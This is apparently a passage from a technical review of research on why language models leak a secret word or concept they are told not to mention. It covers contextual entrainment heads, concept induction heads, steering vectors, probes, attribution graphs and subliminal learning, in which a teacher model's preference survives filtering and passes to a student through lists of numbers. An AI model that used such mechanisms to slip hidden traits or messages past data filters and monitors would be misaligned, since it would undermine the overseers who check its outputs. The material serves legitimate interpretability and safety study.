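The distracting words' logits rose for every kind of context in all five models, GPT-2 XL and four Llama models. Niu and colleagues named the effect *contextual entrainment*. In Llama 3.1 8B, the average rise was 4.1 for related facts, 4.9 for unrelated facts and 4.0 for random words. A rise of 4 multiplies a token's odds by about 55 relative to tokens whose logits stay the same. The distracting words typically started with probabilities between 0.001% and 0.1% and could become 10 to 100 times as likely. The effect persisted in the instruction-following version of Llama 3.1 8B, where random words gained 4.3.

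Meaning still affects the size of the rise. False statements had a stronger effect than true ones, so "bananas are green" raised "green" more than "bananas are white" raised "white".

Niu and colleagues argue that the effect is mechanical because no linguistic or factual reason could explain a boost for random words. This seems too strong. A word that occurs once in a document is more likely than usual to occur again, so a model could learn from ordinary text to raise the logit of any word already in the context. Whatever the cause, a prompt containing "Your secret word is 'violin'" should, on this evidence, make "violin" more likely, and the instruction to hide the word has to overcome that boost.

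The prompts in these experiments contained no instruction to avoid the distracting word. The contexts were also very short, and the answer came directly after the question, so the results don't show how much of the boost remains several hundred words into a story.

### Finding the heads responsible

Llama 3.1 8B has 1,024 attention heads, 32 in each of its 32 layers. Testing every combination of heads is impossible, and testing them one at a time misses heads that can stand in for each other. Niu and colleagues instead used a *differentiable mask*, which gives each head an on/off switch and learns the settings by gradient descent, the same method that trains the network itself. In simplified form, the search minimises

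$$z_{\text{distracting}} - z_{\text{correct}} + \frac{\lambda}{H}\sum_{h=1}^{H} q_h$$

where the two $z$ terms are logits, $H$ is the number of heads and $q_h$ is the probability that head $h$ is off. The first part rewards switch settings that favor the correct answer over the distracting one. The last part penalises switching off many heads. Gradient descent needs to know how a small change would affect the result, and an on/off switch doesn't change by small amounts. The program therefore uses real on/off settings when it runs the model, but calculates the gradient from the smooth probabilities behind them. The model's own weights don't change.

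For questions about capital cities, the search selected 36 heads, or 3.5% of the total. The table shows the distracting city's average logit and average rank among all vocabulary tokens, on test questions that the search hadn't used.

| | Logit without context | Logit with context | Rank without context | Rank with context |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All heads on | 8.75 | 12.99 | 1,756.7 | 37.5 |
| 36 heads off | 7.87 | 8.01 | 1,707.3 | 1,289.6 |

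The context raises the distracting city's logit by 4.24 when all heads are on, but by only 0.14 when the 36 heads are off. Turning them off also drops the city's average rank from 37.5 to 1,289.6, while the correct capital stays in first place. Because the researchers changed only these heads, the result is causal evidence that entrainment on these questions depends on them, though the questions draw on just 24 facts.

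The 36 heads are one set whose removal works, but the model may contain others that can produce the same effect, so the exact number means less than it seems to. When Niu and colleagues repeated the search five times for the same kind of question, it returned between 60 and 96 heads each time. Any two of these sets shared 32 to 55% of their combined heads. Random sets would share only 3 to 5%, so the search isn't selecting heads at random. But several different sets evidently work, perhaps because some heads take over when others are off.

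Niu and colleagues ran the search separately for 15 kinds of fact and found 30 to 110 heads for each. They concluded that the heads are specific to the kind of fact. If so, we could infer little about secret words from these results, since "your secret word is violin" doesn't resemble any of those facts.

Zheng and Shi (2026), in *From Relation-Specific Heads to Shared Interventions*, tested that conclusion on the same model with 19 kinds of relation, from capitals to the colors of objects. A typical prompt was "The capital of Japan is Tokyo. The capital of China is". They ran one search for each relation and one on a mixture of them all, keeping the 80 top-ranked heads each time. On average, a single-relation set shared about 33 heads with the mixed set, compared with about 6 expected by chance. Of the 80 heads in the mixed set, 75 also appeared in at least one single-relation set. That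 is weaker evidence, because 19 sets of 80 cover most of the model's heads, so about 63 would appear by chance.

Zheng and Shi also measured how much switching off each set of heads reversed the distracting sentence's effect. The sentence had narrowed the gap between the correct and distracting logits, and they calculated what percentage of this loss was recovered. Switching off the mixed set restored 146% on average and the single-relation sets 140%. Switching off sets of 80 random heads narrowed the gap slightly further.

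Figures above 100% mean that switching the heads off did more than cancel the distraction. Zheng and Shi therefore tried a gentler intervention, in which they saved the heads' outputs at the final position from a run without the distracting sentence and inserted them into the distracted run. This recovered 60.4% of the loss in a sample of 100 cases, which is probably a fairer estimate of how much of the distraction reaches the answer directly through these heads. The overlap between sets also appeared in Mistral 7B and Qwen2.5 7B.

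Entrainment also affects whole sentences. Liu and Chu (2026), in *Sentence-Level Contextual Entrainment in Large Language Models*, studied 26 models from seven families. When they put a sentence such as "Paris is part of France" before the question "Which country is Tokyo in?", the models became more likely to answer with that same sentence. This happened with both facts and opinions.

Liu and Chu looked for the responsible attention heads in six of the models. Across these models, the sentence's log-probability rose by an average of 2.02 per token, which makes each token about 7.5 times as likely. They then ran searches for 16 kinds of fact and collected the heads switched off in at least half of the searches, which were 2 to 4% of each model's heads. Switching off this shared group reduced the rise to 1.11 and slightly lowered accuracy on other questions. Switching off an equal number of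 random heads left the rise at 2.01, while switching off the full set for each kind of fact reduced it to 0.05.

Both studies find a common group of heads that bring forward words from the context, and other heads that matter for particular kinds of content. The common group makes it more plausible that the same heads act on a secret word in a story prompt, but nobody has tested this yet.

### Copying a word and copying its meaning

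*Induction heads* are an older and better-known explanation of repetition. If a text contains "A B" and later reaches "A" again, an induction head attends to the token that followed the first "A" and raises the logit of "B". This works even for nonsense sequences, but only when "A" recurs. After "Your secret word is violin", an induction head would raise the logit of "violin" if the text repeated "secret word is", which a short story about an old shop is unlikely to do. Entrainment doesn't need this repetition, so it is more relevant to secrets.

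The experiments don't completely separate entrainment from induction. Zheng and Shi's prompts repeat the same phrasing, which would also trigger induction heads, so their sets of heads may include some. Liu and Chu calculate a sentence's probability one token at a time, given the sentence's earlier words, so an induction head can supply "France" after "Paris is part of". Niu and colleagues' random single words are the clearest evidence for entrainment without an induction trigger.

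As described so far, both effects raise the logit of "violin", the one word that the story leaves out, so neither explains thematic leakage. For the theme to appear in the story, attention must also carry the word's meaning, and Feucht and colleagues found heads that do this.

Their test used words of several tokens, such as "waxwing", which splits into "w", "ax" and "wing". A prompt contained a string of random tokens followed by "waxwing", then the same random string again and the single token "w". Feucht and colleagues took a head's output from the position just before that final "w", inserted it into a run on a prompt whose first half contained other tokens, and checked whether "ax" became more likely as the next token. A head that copies one token at a time would carry only "w" at that point, so a head that makes "ax" more likely must already carry more of the word.

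The heads that passed this test were mostly different from the ones that copied random tokens. Feucht and colleagues call the first group concept induction heads and the second token induction heads. Token heads attend to the next token to be copied, while concept heads attend to the end of the whole word, where networks tend to store its meaning.

Ablation confirmed that concept heads and token heads have different functions. Without its top concept heads, Llama 2 7B got worse at translating words and at giving synonyms and antonyms, but it could still copy nonsense. Removing its top token heads instead left it able to translate but unable to copy nonsense. With 32 token heads off, it also began to paraphrase sentences it was supposed to copy, changing "I have reread, not without pleasure, my comments to his lines" to "I have reread my comments on his lines".

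In another experiment, Feucht and colleagues took the outputs of concept heads while the model was translating "child" from Spanish to Italian and inserted them into a run that was translating a different word from Japanese to Chinese. The model wrote the Chinese word for "child", so the heads had carried the word's meaning but not its language.

In *Vector Arithmetic in Concept and Token Subspaces*, Feucht, Wallace and Bau (2025) later used the weights of the same heads to filter the residual stream of Llama 2 7B. With the filtered vectors, "Athens" minus "Greece" plus "China" is closest to "Beijing". Such sums gave the right answer 80% of the time, compared with 47% for unfiltered vectors.

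These findings suggest how a story could be about a violin without using the word. If the prohibition mainly lowers the logit of "violin" itself, concept heads could keep copying the word's meaning to each new position, where it would make "strings" and "bow" more likely. The paraphrasing model is a loose parallel, since it also kept the meaning but not the exact words.

But this is an inference, because no one has traced concept heads in a model that was told to hide a concept. In the experiments, the paraphrasing came from switching heads off, not from an instruction. The tasks also involved putting the same concept in another form, whereas a story that leaks "violin" brings in related things such as a music shop. Other parts of the network, perhaps the feed-forward layers, would have to supply the link from the concept to those related things.

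### Does the effect grow with model size?

Holtzman and West found that stories leaked more in larger models, though small models may be poor judges of their own stories. Liu and Chu found the opposite trend for entrainment on whole sentences, which was weaker in larger models. In Alibaba's Qwen3 family, putting an opinion in the prompt raised its log-probability by 3.91 per token in the 0.6-billion-parameter model and by 3.35 in the 32-billion model. The effect in the larger model is still large, equivalent to making each token 29 times as likely, compared with 50 times in the smaller one. The effect also shrank with size in the other three families they tested at several sizes.

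By contrast, the effect on text that was not in the prompt grew with model size. When the prompt contained an opinion, a different sentence on a similar topic gained about 0.4 to 0.6 per token in the smallest models and 0.8 to 1.0 in the largest. Liu and Chu suggest that small models mostly repeat tokens, while large models extract the topic or style of the context and favor anything that matches it. This would explain why verbatim repetition weakens with size while thematic leakage grows, but it is a conjecture because they didn't look inside the models for the two processes.

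The evidence for it is also weaker than it first appears. The "different sentence" was the opposite opinion on the same issue, so it probably shares many words with the sentence in the prompt, and part of its gain could be ordinary entrainment on those words. A second comparison reduces this problem by using an opinion that answers another question. The gain for that opinion also grew with model size, from 0.06 to 0.27 in Qwen3, but remained small.

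Entrainment doesn't always fall with size either. Kukreja, Sah and colleagues (2026), in *Better and Worse with Scale*, measured single tokens in seven Cerebras-GPT models with 111 million to 13 billion parameters. They fitted the average logit rise $E$ to a power of the model's size $N$:

$$E(N) = a \cdot N^{b}$$

A negative $b$ means that the boost shrinks as models grow. The result depended on what the context contained.

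| Context | Exponent $b$ | Trend in larger models |
|---|---|---|
| False statement | −0.33 | Falls (9.69 to 2.30) |
| Related fact | −0.14 | Falls (7.06 to 3.90) |
| Unrelated fact | +0.09 | Rises |
| Random word | +0.22 | Rises (0.82 to 1.97) |

The same split appeared in the Pythia family. Kukreja and colleagues suggest that larger models are better both at copying and at rejecting statements that conflict with what they know, and that the second ability does not apply when the context is a random word. They measured only outputs, so this too is conjecture. Their results also conflict on one point with Liu and Chu's sentence-level test, in which false statements gained slightly *more* in larger models.

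A secret word most resembles the unrelated contexts, for which the boost grew with size, because it is neither a false claim nor a fact related to the request for a story. There may therefore be less conflict to explain than the headline results suggest.

Feucht and colleagues studied concept heads only in models with about 7 to 8 billion parameters. Measuring these heads in models of different sizes from one family could test Liu and Chu's explanation more directly, by showing whether the heads' influence grows along with thematic leakage.

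### Attention to a forbidden word

Ramnauth and Scassellati measured attention while a prohibition was in force. In Llama 3.1 8B, they compared prompts that forbid a concept ("Do not mention white bear") with prompts that ask for it ("Include white bear in the description"), and recorded how much attention went to the words that name it. They had expected more attention under the prohibition. Averaged over all heads, there was slightly less. (The averages and the difference that they print don't match, so only the direction is usable.)

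Contrary to this average, some heads in the middle layers gave the forbidden concept a larger share of attention under the prohibition than under the request to include it. The largest increase was 0.068 (95% confidence interval 0.061 to 0.076), in layer 14, head 4, followed by 0.059 in layer 12, head 29. These effects are far too consistent across 129 pairs of prompts to be due to chance, even allowing for the number of heads in the model.

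The cause of these increases is harder to identify because the two instructions differ in more than their meaning. "White bear" comes at the end of the prohibition but in the middle of the request, so a head that attends more to recent words, or to the ends of sentences, could show an increase that has nothing to do with forbidding.

Ramnauth and Scassellati also compared the prohibition with an unrelated one, such as "Do not mention flowers". Averaged over all heads, the difference was not statistically significant. The same two heads again showed the largest increases, 0.053 and 0.041, but this comparison used only seven pairs of prompts, presumably because a prompt that forbids flowers rarely contains the words "white bear". In the few that do, replacing "flowers" with "white bear" in the prohibition adds another mention of the concept for a head to attend to. So the control doesn't show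 that these heads respond to the prohibition itself.

Even a real increase would be an increase in $a_{ij}$, which is only half of each term in the formula for a head's output. Ramnauth and Scassellati didn't measure what the heads copy, and they caution against treating attention as a complete account of causal influence. Layer 14, head 4 might copy the meaning of "white bear" and so contribute to leakage. It might instead copy a signal that lowers the logit of "bear", in which case more attention would mean better suppression. Or the vectors it copies might have almost no effect. (Attention to a forbidden word also turns out to be a poor predictor of whether the model will go on to write it, as discussed below.)

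An ablation could distinguish these possibilities. If the model named the forbidden concept more often with this head turned off, the head would be helping to suppress the word. If the model still avoided the word but wrote less about ice and snow, the head would be contributing to the leak. Niu and colleagues, and Zheng and Shi, mapped entrainment heads in the same model, so it would be easy to check whether this head is one of them.

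## How the concept sits in the hidden state and tilts word choice

If a secret word affects a story, the residual-stream vector at the position where the model is writing must differ from the one it would have computed without the secret. To find out what the difference consists of, researchers need a concept direction. The usual one is a difference between two averages, computed in the same way as a steering vector:

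$$v = \underbrace{\frac{1}{|P|}\sum_{h \in P} h}_{\text{average with the concept}} - \underbrace{\frac{1}{|N|}\sum_{h \in N} h}_{\text{average without it}}$$

All the vectors come from the same layer. Averaging removes most of what is specific to a single text, and the subtraction removes what the two groups share, such as English grammar. Any other systematic difference between the groups remains. If the violin texts were concert reviews and the others were recipes, the resulting vector would point towards reviews as well as violins. *Disentangling Steering Vectors* (Hiramatsu, Atarashi and colleagues, 2026) treats such vectors as composites of several concepts and cites a "happiness" vector that also made a model comply with harmful requests.

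This mixing makes it harder to control a model precisely. A violin direction that also contains music and polished wood is also a plausible source of thematic leakage, since both turn up in a story that avoids the word "violin".

### From a direction to a tilt

To steer a model, a researcher replaces $h$ with $h + \alpha v$, where $\alpha$ sets the strength. The effect on word choice is easiest to follow if the addition comes after the last layer. The logit of token $t$ is then $z_t = h \cdot u_t$, where $u_t$ is the token's column of the unembedding matrix, and steering changes it to

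$$(h + \alpha v)\cdot u_t = z_t + \alpha\,(v \cdot u_t)$$

Softmax raises $e$ to the power of each logit, which turns this sum into a product:

$$p'_t = \frac{p_t\, e^{\alpha (v \cdot u_t)}}{\sum_m p_m\, e^{\alpha (v \cdot u_m)}}$$

A token's new probability is therefore proportional to its old probability times $e^{\alpha (v \cdot u_t)}$, where $v \cdot u_t$ is the token's alignment with the direction. Steering shifts the whole distribution towards well-aligned tokens.

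Nothing in the formula explains why "bow" should align with a violin direction. Taimeskhanov, Vaiter and Garreau (2026), in *Towards Understanding Steering Strength*, supply a reason, using a simplified model with no layers between a context's vector and the unembedding. If this model has learned its training data perfectly and $v$ is a difference of averages, the alignment equals the following quantity, plus a constant that is the same for every token and cancels out:

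$$M(t) = \big(\text{average of } \log p_t \text{ over } P\big) - \big(\text{average of } \log p_t \text{ over } N\big)$$

A word aligns with the violin direction to the extent that it is more likely in violin texts than in others. "Bow" and "strings" both align with it, so strengthening the direction makes both words more likely, without a separate mechanism for each. *Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering* (2025) derives a similar rule for whole concepts, in which each unit of strength adds a fixed amount to the concept's log-odds.

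Researchers usually steer real transformers at a middle layer. The formula then covers only the direct path to the output, as direct logit attribution does, and leaves out the added vector's effects through later layers.

Steering a real model towards a concept makes a family of related words more likely. When Taimeskhanov and colleagues steered strongly towards "medical", the most likely next tokens included "cardiovascular", "clinical" and "patients". For "math", they included "algebra", "geometric" and "Pythagorean". At lower strengths, the effect is spread over more words. As the strength increases, most related words first become more likely, then lose probability to the few that align best. The researchers saw this rise and fall in models ranging from a small GPT-2 to ones with several billion parameters.

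An invented example shows how a tilt can survive a ban on the word itself. Suppose that, without the secret, a model would set 2% of its stories in an orchestra, and that the secret "violin" adds 2 to the log-odds of that setting. The odds are then $e^2 \approx 7.4$ times as high, and the probability becomes

$$\frac{0.02\,e^{2}}{0.02\,e^{2} + 0.98} \approx 0.13$$

Suppose the prohibition also sets the probability of the word "violin" to zero. Softmax distributes the lost probability among the remaining words in proportion to what they already had. The ratio between any two of them stays the same, so "orchestra" keeps its 13% advantage.

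The same shift has much less effect where the model has little choice of next word. If the text so far is "Once upon a" and "time" has a probability of 99.9%, adding 2 to the log-odds of all the alternatives lowers that probability only to 99.3%. This would explain why short jokes leaked so little in the secret-word experiment.

### How small tilts add up

A shift of 2 is large, but a much smaller one can matter over a whole story. If each story has 30 places where a musical detail could appear, each with a 2% chance, 45% of stories will contain at least one. A shift of just 0.5 raises the chance at each place to 3.3% and the share of stories to 63%. The first detail also makes later ones more likely, because it becomes part of the context.

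A reader can also add up clues that are too weak to notice one at a time. Imagine an ideal reader who knows every token's probability with the secret and without it. For each token, the logarithm of the ratio between the two is a small piece of evidence, and the reader adds these up. If $s$ is the typical size of this logarithm and each text has $n$ tokens, a rough calculation gives the ideal reader's score in the two-text test as

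$$\text{score} \approx \Phi\!\left(s\sqrt{n/2}\right)$$

where $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution. A 450-word story has about 600 tokens. With $s = 0.05$, which means that the secret typically changes a token's probability by about 5%, the score is about 81%. That is slightly above the best result that Holtzman and West measured.

A change of this size would do almost no visible damage to the writing. Taimeskhanov and colleagues prove that, for small strengths, the loss in a steered model's ability to predict ordinary text grows with the square of the strength. In the example, that loss is about $s^2/2$, or 0.001 per token in natural-log units.

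Real readers don't know these probabilities, and they look for themes instead of adding up logarithms. The tilts in stories that leak the concept are therefore probably larger than 5%, at least at the few points that decide the setting and the main objects. But the calculation shows that even a faintly active concept can make a story identifiable in principle.

### Telling a model not to think about aquariums

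A tilt of this kind requires the direction to be active while the model is writing. Lindsey (2026), in *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, measured this in nine of Anthropic's Claude models, from the Claude 3 series to Opus 4.1. Each model had to copy out a sentence while either thinking or not thinking about an unrelated word, such as "aquariums". To find the word's direction, Lindsey gave the model the prompt "Tell me about aquariums", took the vector just before the answer began and subtracted the average of the corresponding vectors for other words. The measure of activity was the cosine between this direction and the vector $h$ at each token of the copied sentence:

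$$\cos(h, v) = \frac{h \cdot v}{\|h\|\,\|v\|}$$

The model writes the same sentence under both instructions, so differences in wording can't produce a difference in the cosine. The measurement also skips the instruction, so it can't simply pick up the word "aquariums" there.

In every model, the concept was more active under "think" than under "don't think". In most models, even under "don't think", it was more active than a set of unrelated words. The gap between the two instructions usually appeared in the second half of the network and narrowed towards the end. It was larger in older and less capable models. Offering a reward for thinking about the word worked about as well as the direct instruction. A sentence that only mentioned the word, such as "I don't often think about aquariums", produced a much smaller gap or none.

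The models differed most at the final layer. In the Claude 3 models, the concept's representation was still above baseline there. Lindsey compares this to a "motor impulse" to say the word. In Opus 4.1, the representation had faded to baseline, so Lindsey concludes that it has practically no effect on the output.

That conclusion may not hold for thematic leakage. A middle layer could use an active "violin" direction to strengthen "concert hall", and later layers could then remove "violin" but leave "concert hall" in place. The violin direction would appear inactive at the final layer, even though it had already influenced word choice. A copying task can't reveal this effect because it leaves the model almost no choice of words.

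Lindsey used unrelated words as a baseline, but a test of the prohibition needs two other baselines. A 2026 replication on Google's open model Gemma 3 27B used Lindsey's 50 words and 50 sentences and added one of these baselines, a prompt that never mentions the concept. The concept was barely more active when the model was told not to think about it than when the prompt never mentioned it. Telling the model to think about the concept produced an increase at least ten times as large.

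The replication also used a network that describes a residual-stream vector in ordinary language. A judge model scored how clearly each description referred to the concept, from 0 to 100. The average scores were 54.4 for "think", 1.2 for "don't think" and 0.04 for no mention. Under "think", the concept was strongest where it could have been the next word, such as after "the" or "of". A tilt could affect the choice of a noun at these positions.

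The model can still respond to a forbidden word when activity is low. In 4 of 2,500 "don't think" runs, Gemma failed to copy the sentence exactly, each time because the sentence contained the forbidden word. When told not to think about snow, it changed "covered with snow" to "covered with white".

A second replication covered 14 open models from the Qwen3, Gemma 3 and Tulu 3 families, with 0.3 to 235 billion parameters. In all of them, telling the model to think about a concept made it more active than unrelated words, while telling the model not to think about it left it about as active as those words, and often slightly more. The gap between the two instructions showed no clear trend with model size. Since even the smallest model had this gap, a simple mechanism seems more likely than elaborate self-monitoring. For example, the instruction might mark a word as worth attending to. The concept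 faded before the final layer most clearly in the two largest Qwen3 models. Models in which it did not fade still copied the sentences correctly, so a concept can be active at the last layer without appearing in the text.

*Did I See It or Think It?* (Khezresmaeilzadeh, Azizi et al., November 2026) extended the test to models that also process images. Gemma 3 27B was given a picture and wrote "This is a photo of a" followed by the name of the object. It was also told either to imagine a different object or not to think about that object. At layers 37 to 61 of 62, the absent object's direction was more active when the model was told to imagine it than when it was told not to think about it, for 95 to 99% of the 150 concepts. For an unrelated control concept, the figure was between 35 and 59%. This is strong evidence that the instruction changes the hidden state. But both instructions mention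 the absent object, so the comparison doesn't show that a forbidden object's direction stays more active than that of an object that was never mentioned.

These experiments suggest that a concept is much less active when a model is told not to think about it than when it is told to, and, at least in Gemma, only slightly more active than a concept the prompt never mentions. They may understate how active the concept is in a secret-keeping task, where the model is told not to mention it but isn't told not to think about it. The calculation above shows that faint activity could be enough for leakage, but a cosine can't be converted into a shift in log-odds without knowing how later layers respond to that activity.

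### Probes that can read the instruction

Ramnauth and Scassellati tested "do not mention" instructions using linear probes on Llama 3.1 8B. They trained a probe for each concept on texts that involve it and similar texts that don't, then applied the probes to prompts that request the concept, forbid it or leave it out. A score near 1 means the probe detects the concept. The scores below come from the positions of the words associated with the concept.

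| Layer | Concept absent | Concept forbidden | Concept requested |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.22 | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| 4 | 0.07 | 0.88 | 0.87 |
| 12 | 0.14 | 0.83 | 0.90 |
| 20 | 0.24 | 0.86 | 0.90 |
| 32 | 0.26 | 0.85 | 0.87 |

From layer 8 onwards, the forbidden concept scores slightly below the requested one and far above the absent one. Ramnauth and Scassellati conclude that the forbidden concept remains "representationally recoverable" even when the model never writes it.

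Like any probe for a forbidden concept, this one may only be detecting the word in the prompt. The first row of the table supports this objection. Layer 0 is the embedding lookup, before any attention or feed-forward layer has run, and the gap between "forbidden" and "absent" is already 0.58 there, compared with 0.59 at layer 32. Nearly all of the final gap could therefore come from the presence of the words.

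Ramnauth and Scassellati also tried averaging over every token in the text, but this doesn't remove the problem because the average still includes the forbidden words. With this averaging, the gap was largest at layer 1 (0.79 versus 0.16).

A prohibition that describes the concept without naming it is a better test, but it is also open to the objection. "Do not mention or allude to a large white mammal living in arctic regions" is close to a dictionary definition of a polar bear. Such prompts gave average scores of 0.55 in Llama, 0.46 in Mistral 7B and 0.54 in Gemma 7B, compared with 0.09 to 0.14 when the concept was absent and 0.55 to 0.77 when the models were asked for it. So the models combine the words of a description into something like the concept, but this doesn't show that the concept stays active once they start writing.

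Applying the probe only to the last token comes closer to answering that question, since this position holds whatever the model has carried forward. Here the gap between the forbidden concept and the absent one was largest at layer 3 (0.67 versus 0.39) and shrank in deeper layers. The requested concept stayed easy to detect through the middle and later layers. Ramnauth and Scassellati suggest that the model briefly activates the forbidden concept while processing the instruction, and that later layers weaken it.

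Even the peak at layer 3 may be partly due to word order. At that layer, the requested concept scored only 0.37, no better than an absent one. The most likely reason is its distance from the end of the instruction. "Do not mention white bear" ends with the concept, whereas "Include white bear in the description" has three more words after it, and three layers may not be enough to carry the concept to the end. A fair comparison would put the concept in the same place in both instructions.

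The high scores in the table mostly confirm that the prompt contains the forbidden word. The fading in deeper layers is harder to explain away, and it agrees with Lindsey's finding that requested and forbidden concepts separate in the second half of the network. Both results suggest that the prohibition weakens the concept rather than leaving it fully active.

### A preference that marks lists of numbers

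A preference in a model's prompt can affect even the lists of numbers it writes, though numbers, unlike story settings and imagery, give a concept almost no way to show. Alex Cloud and colleagues discovered this effect in 2025 and called it *subliminal learning*. In the procedure described in *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (Blank, Bhatia and colleagues, 2026), a "teacher" model receives a system prompt such as "You love cats" and writes thousands of number sequences. The researchers filter out anything that refers to the animal. They then train a "student", a fresh copy of the same model, on 10,000 of these sequences and ask it 50 questions such as "What is your favorite animal?" The student names cats more often than it did before training.

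The numbers must depend on the preference, or the student could not have picked it up. This is therefore a form of leakage, even though the teacher's prompt contains no instruction to hide the preference.

One explanation relies on linked tokens. A model has far more tokens than its residual stream has dimensions, so the vectors $u_t$ of unrelated tokens inevitably overlap a little. The tilt formula then implies that a direction that raises "owl" also slightly raises certain numbers. Blank and colleagues credit this account to Zur and colleagues, but also report a finding by Schrodi and colleagues that the effect survives when the training data leaves out the linked tokens, so overlap between individual tokens can't fully explain it.

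Blank and colleagues propose that the prompt acts like a steering vector. They averaged the teacher's residual-stream vectors under "You love cats" and subtracted the average under a neutral prompt, measuring both at the marker that opens the model's answer. When they replaced the system prompt with the resulting vector, students trained on the teacher's numbers still acquired the preference. Keeping the prompt but removing the vector from the teacher's activations eliminated nearly all of the effect.

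The second test is more informative because the prompt was still there. The model could have used any other route from the prompt to the numbers, but evidently it mostly didn't.

Across 16 animals in the model Qwen2.5 7B, students tended to learn best the preferences that the same vector could produce directly (a rank correlation of 0.75). For raccoons, rabbits, giraffes and frogs, adding the vector produced no preference, and the students learned none. If secrets in stories work in a similar way, words whose vectors steer a story easily should leak most. "Lighthouse" and "bracket" would be good words to test first.

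The vector accounts for only part of the effect. Removing its direction from a trained student eliminated a little over half of the student's new preference. The effect was much weaker in Gemma 3 4B, and it did not appear when the researchers trained all of a student's weights instead of a small add-on.

Other studies also replaced prompts with vectors. *Subliminal Learning is Non-Semantic Distillation* (2026) built vectors for 55 animals from prompts of the form "Tell me about owls", much as Lindsey did, and found that they pass on a preference effectively. In *Subliminal Steering* (2026), vectors optimised for this purpose worked better than prompts in all four models tested, including Llama 3.2 3B, in which earlier work had found no subliminal learning from a prompt.

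Subliminal learning is an extreme example of how faint a concept's trace in text can be, but it tells us little about what a reader would notice. The student model trains on thousands of the teacher model's outputs, while a reader in the two-text test sees only two stories. The student also usually has to be a copy of the teacher. Readers don't need to match the writer in this way, since Claude Opus detected the hidden concept in DeepSeek's stories better than DeepSeek did.

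Blank and colleagues' account fits this contrast. Adding a concept's vector affects meaning in ways that are similar across models, and also has odd side effects specific to one model. Filtering number lists removes the effects on meaning but leaves the side effects. Banning the word "violin" removes very little of the effect on meaning, so a different model can still recognise the theme.

### Whether the prompt works through the direction

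Steering experiments leave little doubt that adding a direction can put a concept into a text. Khezresmaeilzadeh and colleagues asked Gemma 3 27B for one-sentence captions of 108 photographs while adding the direction of an object that wasn't in the picture. The object appeared in 87% of the captions. It never appeared when they added nothing, a random direction or the direction of a different object. Here too, steering affected free descriptions far more than answers to a yes-or-no question. When asked directly whether the object was in the picture, the model said yes for 12 to 19% of the photographs, compared with 7% without steering, and random directions had a similar effect.

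Lindsey reports an example that looks even more like a leaked secret. He told Claude Opus 4.1 that he might insert a "thought" into its activations and asked whether it noticed one. After he added the direction for "ocean", the model answered, "I don't detect an injected thought. The ocean remains calm and undisturbed."

As with any steering experiment, the prompt may work by a different mechanism from the steering vector. A head in a late layer might attend directly to "violin" in the prompt and make "bow" more likely without strengthening the general violin direction at the position where the model is writing. In Llama 3.2 3B, a steering vector passed on a preference but a prompt did not, so the two can have different effects.

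To test whether the concept's direction in the hidden state tilts word choice, researchers could remove it during a secret-keeping task, as Blank and colleagues did with the teacher's preference. Holtzman and West didn't look inside the models. Ramnauth and Scassellati describe their evidence as correlational and list steering among the methods that could establish a causal role.

Such a test could work as follows. The model has the secret "violin" and the prohibition in its prompt and writes a story. At each new token, the researcher also runs the story so far under a prompt without a secret, which gives a second vector $h_0$ at the same position. With $\hat v$ as the violin direction scaled to length one, the researcher then replaces $h$ with

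$$h' = h - (h \cdot \hat v)\,\hat v + (h_0 \cdot \hat v)\,\hat v$$

This replacement gives the violin direction the strength it would have had without the secret and changes nothing else. Blank and colleagues made a similar replacement in their students, because setting a direction to zero can put the network into a state it never normally reaches. The replacement must be made at many layers, since heads in each later layer can read "violin" from the prompt again. It should leave the prompt's own vectors unchanged, because altering them may remove the information about which word to avoid.

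If the score in the two-text test then fell to about 50%, while the same procedure with the "cactus" direction left it unchanged, the secret would have been affecting the stories through the violin direction. If the score stayed at 79%, the concept must be affecting the stories by another route, or through several directions including this one. If the word "violin" began to appear in the stories, the model must have been using the direction to avoid the word, so the activity that causes the leak would also help keep the secret.

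## What feature circuits show about a concept that is active but unspoken

A concept direction can show that "violin" is active at some point in a story, but not what activated it or which later steps depend on it. Showing that takes a *feature circuit*, a map of which features affect which others and, finally, which output tokens. *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025) presents such maps, called *attribution graphs*, for Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku.

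### How to build an attribution graph

An attribution graph explains one output token after one prompt. The main obstacle is the feed-forward layers, whose neurons are hard to interpret one by one. Researchers get around this with a *transcoder*, a separate network that receives the same input $h$ as a feed-forward layer and learns to predict the layer's output. Hanna and Ameisen (2026), in *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale*, write it as

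$$z = f(W_{\text{enc}}\,h + b_{\text{enc}}), \qquad \hat{y} = W_{\text{dec}}\,z + b_{\text{dec}}$$

Here $z$ lists how active each feature is, and training keeps nearly all of its entries at zero. A sparse autoencoder reconstructs its input, whereas a transcoder predicts the result of a layer's computation and can therefore replace that layer. Lindsey and colleagues used a transcoder with 30 million features, each of which can contribute to the output of every later layer. The companion paper *Circuit Tracing* calls the model with these substitutes a "replacement model".

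The replacement is never exact, so the graph includes *error nodes* that make up the difference on the given prompt. Nobody can interpret these. The method also copies the attention weights from the original model and treats them as constants. Everything between one feature and the next is then linear, and the input to a feature $t$ is a sum of separate contributions:

$$\text{input}_t = \sum_s a_s\, w_{s\to t} + \text{constant}$$

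Each term is an edge of the graph, equal to the activity $a_s$ of an earlier node times the strength $w_{s\to t}$ of its connection to $t$. Researchers trace these edges back from the output token's logit to the words of the prompt, delete the weak ones and group features with similar meanings.

In the graph for the prompt "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is", "Dallas" leads to "Texas", and "Texas" and "capital" together lead to "Austin". Because the graph describes the replacement model, Lindsey and colleagues tested it on the original model. Turning down the "Dallas" features weakened the "Texas" features but not those for naming a capital. When they replaced the "Texas" features with "California" ones, the model answered "Sacramento".

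Many graphs are less informative than this. Lindsey and colleagues estimate that the method gave them satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and the examples they published are from the successes. Researchers also score a graph's completeness, which *Cross-Layer TopK* (2026) describes as the fraction of influence that passes through features rather than error nodes.

### A rhyme word that shapes the line before it

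The best-known graph shows a word that is active well before the model writes it. Lindsey and colleagues asked for a rhyming couplet that begins "He saw a carrot and had to grab it", and the model continued, "His hunger was like a starving rabbit". In the graph for "rabbit", features for the sound of "it" activated features for "rabbit" and "habit" at the line break, before the second line began. These in turn contributed to features at the end of the second line that raise the logit of "rabbit". A program that writes one token at a time could instead leave the choice of a rhyme until the end of the line.

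The "rabbit" features also affected the words in between. In the graph for "like", they activated features for comparisons, which make phrases such as "like a" more likely. When the researchers suppressed the "rabbit" features, the model wrote a different lead-in that suits "habit".
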